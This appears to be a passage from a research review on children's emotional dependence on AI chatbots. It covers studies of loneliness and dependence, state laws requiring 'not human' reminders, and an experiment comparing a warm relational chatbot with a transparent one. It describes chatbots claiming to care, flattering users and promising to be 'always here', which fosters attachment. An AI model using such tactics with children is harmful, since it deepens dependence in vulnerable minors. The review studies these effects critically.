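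The largest experiment on this question, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 adults for four weeks. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, roughly 11 per person per day. Before and after the experiment, they answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

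People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and they socialised less. Those more prone to becoming attached to others were lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it.

The researchers didn't assign any of these characteristics, so the chatbot may not have caused the differences. Lonely people may have chosen to use it more. The results for the assigned topics are better evidence of cause. People told to discuss personal matters became slightly lonelier but tended to become less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. A parent who worries only about personal conversations with a chatbot might therefore miss dependence in a teenager who asks it to make every small decision.

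Loneliness in children is also linked to AI use. In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Among children who were often lonely, 14% named a chatbot as their first choice for talking about feelings, compared with 3% of those who hardly ever were. Loneliness and chatbot use probably influence each other. The review of mental health harms cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a two-way link. Anne Maheux, a psychologist quoted by Children and Screens, describes how this could happen with an anxious teenager who avoids people because they make him nervous. He talks to a chatbot instead, gets less practice with people and becomes more nervous.

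Earlier relationships also matter. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes research in which people who fear rejection and strongly want closeness were at greater risk. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* reports a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated their relationship with the chatbot more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms.

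Studies of teenagers have found mostly weak predictors of emotional dependence. *Narcissistic traits and emotional dependence on large language models among adolescents* reports a small-to-medium link between dependence and narcissistic traits, and anxiety mediated only about 4% of that link. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents, argues that heavy reliance on AI is often an attempt to make up for needs that aren't met elsewhere. On that view, dependence is a poor way to meet those needs, but removing it would still leave them unmet.

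### Which of these a lesson could change

An hour-long lesson on next-word prediction is unlikely to help a lonely child make a friend, and it won't undo an expectation of rejection that began long before she used a chatbot. Teachers can address loneliness in other ways, through seating plans, clubs and noticing who eats alone.

Heavy use is a more plausible target. A pupil might spend less time with a chatbot if a lesson made it seem less interesting, although several of the lessons described earlier made people like the machine more. A lesson about pupils' own habits would address heavy use more directly. Namvarpour and colleagues found that teenagers commonly stopped relying on companion chatbots when they recognised that the habit was harming them, became involved in offline life again, or faced new platform restrictions. Schools could teach pupils to recognise signs of harm in themselves,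 such as no longer seeing their friends, but pupils can do this without knowing how language models work.

Of the predictors of dependence, lessons are best placed to change trust and anthropomorphism. *Addicted to AI?* found that impulsivity and anthropomorphic attachment predicted dependence more strongly than trust did. The attachment-anxiety study measured anthropomorphism with statements such as "I think AI is alive". If such beliefs help turn occasional use by lonely people into a nightly habit, correcting them early could prevent some cases of dependence. The Dutch robot experiments give some grounds for hope, since telling children what a robot lacked lowered both mind attribution and personal trust.

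That argument assumes the belief comes first. In a month-long experiment, participants came to see a chatbot designed to seek a relationship as relatively more of a friend than a tool, and their beliefs about AI consciousness also shifted. A teenager's belief that her AI companion cares about her could therefore result partly from using it every night.

### Why a correlation can't settle it

Even if a large survey tested teenagers' knowledge properly and found that those who knew more were less dependent, that wouldn't show that lessons protect them. Consider a 15-year-old who understands language models because she builds them with friends in a coding club. She isn't dependent on a chatbot, mainly because she has those friends and a regular activity. Many teenagers like her would produce the correlation even if knowledge did nothing, in which case teaching the same facts to a lonely classmate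 wouldn't help him.

The opposite result, that children who know more about AI are more dependent on it, could mislead too. A boy who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year may have learned a great deal about it because he is dependent on it. He knows how much of a conversation it can process at once and why its personality changed after an update, because he looked for the reasons when it upset him. If there were many boys like him, a survey would find this result even if a lesson before they started would have kept them from getting so involved.

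Controlling for loneliness and hours of use would remove some of these problems but create others. If knowledge protects children by leading them to use AI less, comparing only children with equal use would hide that effect.

A randomised trial would avoid these problems, because chance would decide who got the lesson. None of the lesson studies described here taught children how language models work and then measured emotional dependence. The studies of dependence, including the four-week trial, didn't teach anyone how the models work. As far as this evidence goes, the claim that these lessons protect children from dependence is therefore untested.

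A trial of whether lessons about AI prevent emotional dependence would be hard to run in ordinary classes because serious dependence is probably rare. If 4% of pupils would otherwise become dependent and a lesson cut that to 3%, researchers would need about 5,300 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer if they recruited lonely teenagers who already use a chatbot every day, because more of them would be at risk, but dependence would also be hardest to prevent in this group.

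## Reminders and changes to how the chatbot talks

American states have begun to regulate chatbots without waiting for a trial of whether lessons help. Some laws require companies to remind users during a conversation that they aren't talking to a human, and newer ones restrict what a chatbot may say to a child. Both kinds of rule apply during the conversation, so they don't depend on a child remembering an earlier lesson when a chatbot says it missed her.

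### What the reminder laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, requires companies to tell users of any age that they are "not communicating with a human". They must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

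This message doesn't explain how the chatbot works or mention feelings. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, says the law also requires a statement that the companion can't feel human emotion, but the enacted text does not. A child could read the reminder every day, agree that her chatbot isn't human, and still believe it gets sad when she leaves.

The law covers only systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. The law might therefore not cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

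The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Companies must state that a chatbot is artificial and not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. When they know that a user is under 18, they must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours they must repeat this and suggest a break. These reminders depend on the company knowing the user's age, so a 13-year-old who told the app she was 20 may not get them.

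By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws of this kind, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares how often eleven of the states require reminders:

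| States | Who gets repeated reminders | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | All users | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Minors | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | All users | Every three hours for adults, every hour for minors |

California's entry will soon be out of date. In September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with much longer ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the new duties start on July 1, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives no later date for deleting the old rules, so California might go six months without requiring repeated reminders for minors.

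From July, companies will have to repeat the notice "periodically" in language that suits a child, with no fixed interval. A three-hour interval would no longer make sense because, unless a parent changes the settings, a child's session will end after one hour and she will be able to chat for only two hours a day. Companies will also have to find out users' ages or give everyone the child protections, so that a 13-year-old who says she is 20 is still protected.

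### The case against reminders

In February 2026 Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper arguing that these reminders may be useless or even harmful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, which makes four claims:

1. People who seek out a chatbot for company already know that it isn't human.
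2. Knowing this doesn't stop them from becoming attached.
3. A reminder may distress someone who is isolated and has only the chatbot to talk to.
4. A reminder may even deepen the attachment, because people confide more readily in something that isn't human, and confiding brings them closer to it.

Good evidence shows that many adult users know they are talking to an AI. In *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, Laestadius told Kokal (2026) about a study she and Campos-Castillo did of what users of the companion chatbot Replika reported. People had formed long friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it was an AI. But Replika advertises itself as an AI, so its users chose it knowing that, unlike a six-year-old who finds a talking animal on her mother's tablet.

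The Replika study also shows that people can become attached despite this knowledge. It had no comparison group without the knowledge, so it can't show that the knowledge makes no difference. In the German experiment with true and false labels, believing that a partner was an AI lowered closeness slightly, so knowledge may weaken a bond without preventing it.

The evidence that reminders cause distress is less direct. The researchers describe a "bittersweet paradox", in which people get comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human. Laestadius also describes Replika users who were very upset when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, some of whom reported feeling suicidal. But a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger is a much bigger shock than a line of text that appears every day. The researchers worry most that a reminder might make a vulnerable user want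 to die to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of one young person who died by suicide, which doesn't show that a reminder would have this effect. It is still a reason to take care, because reminders on a timer appear regardless of the conversation, and one could appear just after a boy has written that he has nobody else.

The claim that reminders deepen attachment has the weakest support. People say they confide in chatbots because a chatbot won't judge them or turn their school against them, and decades of research link confiding to closeness. But neither finding shows that reminders make people confide more, and someone who already confides in a chatbot because it isn't human would learn nothing new from a reminder.

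The argument also has an internal tension. If users already know what the chatbot is, a reminder can upset them or encourage them to confide only by bringing that knowledge to mind. That might also make the chatbot's affection less convincing, as lawmakers hope. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo say only that reminders may do harm, and they call for research on when to send or pause them. Laestadius also thinks the law should forbid chatbots to lie about being human.

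### The case for reminders

Supporters of the New York law think reminders can help even users who already know that a companion is an AI. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the state legislator Alex Bores says that people know this but gradually start treating the companion as a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Researchers made much the same point about children and advertising.

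The case for reminders is strongest in long conversations. A 15-year-old who has spent four hours in a romantic role-play may not have thought about the chatbot being software since the opening notice. California's suggestion to take a break could help her even if her beliefs about the chatbot are accurate, because it addresses how long she uses it. Heavy use was associated with greater dependence in the four-week ChatGPT trial. But a three-hour timer would miss most users, because participants in that trial sent about eleven messages a day, and few of them can have chatted for three hours without stopping.

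Many young children, however, do have something to learn from reminders. The five- and six-year-olds who thought the red panda chatbot had feelings already knew that it wasn't the same as a parent, so telling them that it isn't human would probably change little. Telling them that it has no feelings would address what they believe. Many of them would need someone to read the message aloud, or the chatbot would have to speak it, which New York's law allows.

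Campos-Castillo said in February 2026 that there was no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. The closest experiments with children are the Dutch robot studies. In the first, an adult interrupted 14 times in 12 minutes, with no clear effect on closeness. In the later study, the robot described its own limits, and closeness fell. A reminder every three hours is about 210 times less frequent than the adult's interruptions and gives the child much less information. A larger effect on closeness would therefore be surprising, although a child might see the reminder hundreds of times over a year.

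Reminders are difficult to test on the people they might help or harm most. Laestadius points out that researchers would need to study people in emotional crisis, ethics committees would be reluctant to approve this, and the chatbot companies hold the data. A company could run a safer test by randomly giving ordinary users either hourly reminders or the three-hourly ones the law already requires. It could compare how long the two groups chat, how much they confide and how they feel a month later. This would show whether more frequent reminders help, but not whether having reminders is better than having none.

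### A warm chatbot and a plain one

Changing how a chatbot talks may have a larger effect than interrupting it with reminders. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. All read two conversations, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project.

In the "relational" version, the chatbot says it hates what happened, it cares, and it is "always here to listen to you, anytime". In the "transparent" version, it says that AI doesn't experience feelings but that being ignored can upset students of this age. Both versions encourage the student to talk to her group, and they are almost the same length.

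The researchers then asked the adolescents which chatbot they would rather use, and the parents which they would prefer for their child:

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents wanted neither. Parents liked the transparent chatbot more than their children did, but over half of the parents still chose the relational one. Letting parents pick the style would therefore give many children the relational chatbot.

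The adolescents also rated both chatbots from 1 to 5. Here *d* is calculated from the published averages and spreads:

| Rating | Relational | Transparent | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 |
| Can be trusted | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness wasn't statistically significant in their analysis. This is doubtful, since that difference was larger than the difference in trust, which they did find significant. The plain style may well make a chatbot seem less helpful, and a pupil may then ignore its good advice to talk to her classmates.

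Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 versus 51.9, on a scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10). They also reported more stress and anxiety (51.3 versus 44.9 for anxiety). Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. The groups did not differ reliably in depression, and the differences in loneliness were too small to be clear.

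Two-thirds of the adolescents preferred the relational style, and their average anxiety was close to normal. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were calmer than average. The paper's description of the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents therefore needs some qualification, and not every child who likes a warm chatbot should be treated as at risk.

The adolescents in the experiment responded to a page of text and didn't chat with either chatbot. They answered one question about trust and one about closeness, and the trust question didn't separate trust in the chatbot's answers from personal trust. The researchers didn't measure dependence. Kim and colleagues cite a longer study in which people felt a stronger bond after a week with a relational chatbot than with a non-relational one, so the difference can last beyond a first impression.

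The two versions also differed in many ways, any of which could have caused the fall in closeness. The relational chatbot used "I", praised the student, claimed to care and promised to be there, while the transparent one did none of this and added a disclosure about feelings. If the promise to be there "anytime" was responsible, companies could drop it and keep the sympathy. Researchers could find out by changing one feature at a time, starting with a warm chatbot that also says it has no feelings.

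### Editing out the human touches

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, have made a list of features that such experiments could test. They collected suggestions from earlier papers and asked 350 Americans to rewrite chatbot replies so that they sounded less human. The result is an inventory of 28 kinds of change. Three of them would matter to a child who confides in a chatbot:

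- *Removing interest in the user.* One participant deleted the question "How does this make you feel?"
- *Removing personal tastes.* "My favorite movie is" became "An iconic movie is".
- *Replacing human abilities with technical descriptions.* "I don't remember" became "I have insufficient data".

The third change applies the Raspberry Pi Foundation's advice on vocabulary to the chatbot's words instead of the teacher's. Even the transparent chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't fully follow that advice, since it said that AI "knows" being ignored can be upsetting.

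Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether other readers found the rewritten replies less human, or whether the changes made anyone less attached. Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a chatbot's replies, only five had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Some edits clearly failed. When a chatbot claimed to have been a teenager from 2008 to 2012, one participant changed "teenager" to "young AI", which still implied that it had grown up.

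Removing expressions of doubt could make a chatbot seem less like a person and more like an encyclopedia, so children might trust its wrong answers more. Participants often removed words such as "maybe" from factual replies because doubt sounded human to them. But learners in the study by Tiffany Li and others accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty.

Lawmakers are nevertheless moving from reminders to rules about how chatbots talk. Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from telling a child that they are conscious or capable of emotion, claiming a special understanding of the child, using excessive flattery, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. Companies must also turn off memory of earlier conversations by default, with some exceptions for 16- and 17-year-olds.

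Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed a similar law on October 28, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and leaves the three-hour reminders in place. According to the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the law covers most chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation, including general ones. With minors, these chatbots may not suggest that they feel human emotions, imply a personal relationship, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. They also may not use personal matters that the user mentioned in an earlier session. For example, a chatbot would probably break this rule if it asked a child about the dog she mentioned last week.

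Most of what the relational chatbot said to the student would be hard to defend under either law. The laws therefore target a way of talking that made adolescents feel closer to a chatbot in an experiment. This gives them more support than the reminders have, but it is still an assumption that closeness leads to dependence.

### Lessons, reminders and design compared

The three approaches reach different children at different times:

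| Measure | Whom it reaches | When it acts | Evidence on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Pupils whose schools teach them | Days or years before a conversation | Very little; closeness rose among pupils who programmed Alexa |
| Reminders | Users of chatbots that the law covers, and in some states only minors | At the start, then every one to three hours | Indirect, mainly from robot experiments |
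| Changes in manner | Every child who uses the changed chatbot | In each reply | An experiment with 284 adolescents who read transcripts |

Changing how the chatbot talks requires the least effort from the child, who doesn't have to remember anything, notice a message or draw a conclusion about the chatbot's mind. It also reaches children whose schools teach nothing about AI. The adolescents' ratings of closeness differed by a *d* of about 0.6, compared with about 0.2 in the first Dutch robot experiment. But the adolescents compared two transcripts side by side, which makes a difference in manner easy to notice, so the effect in real use could be much smaller.

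An advantage of lessons is that children take what they learn to every chatbot they use, including those from companies that ignore the law. This could matter most for the adolescents who liked the relational style because they were anxious or got on badly with their families. If the chatbot they know starts to sound impersonal, they have the strongest reason to look for a warmer one. The companies that still offer a warmer chatbot to children may also be the least careful about reminders, age checks and what their chatbots say to a child in distress.
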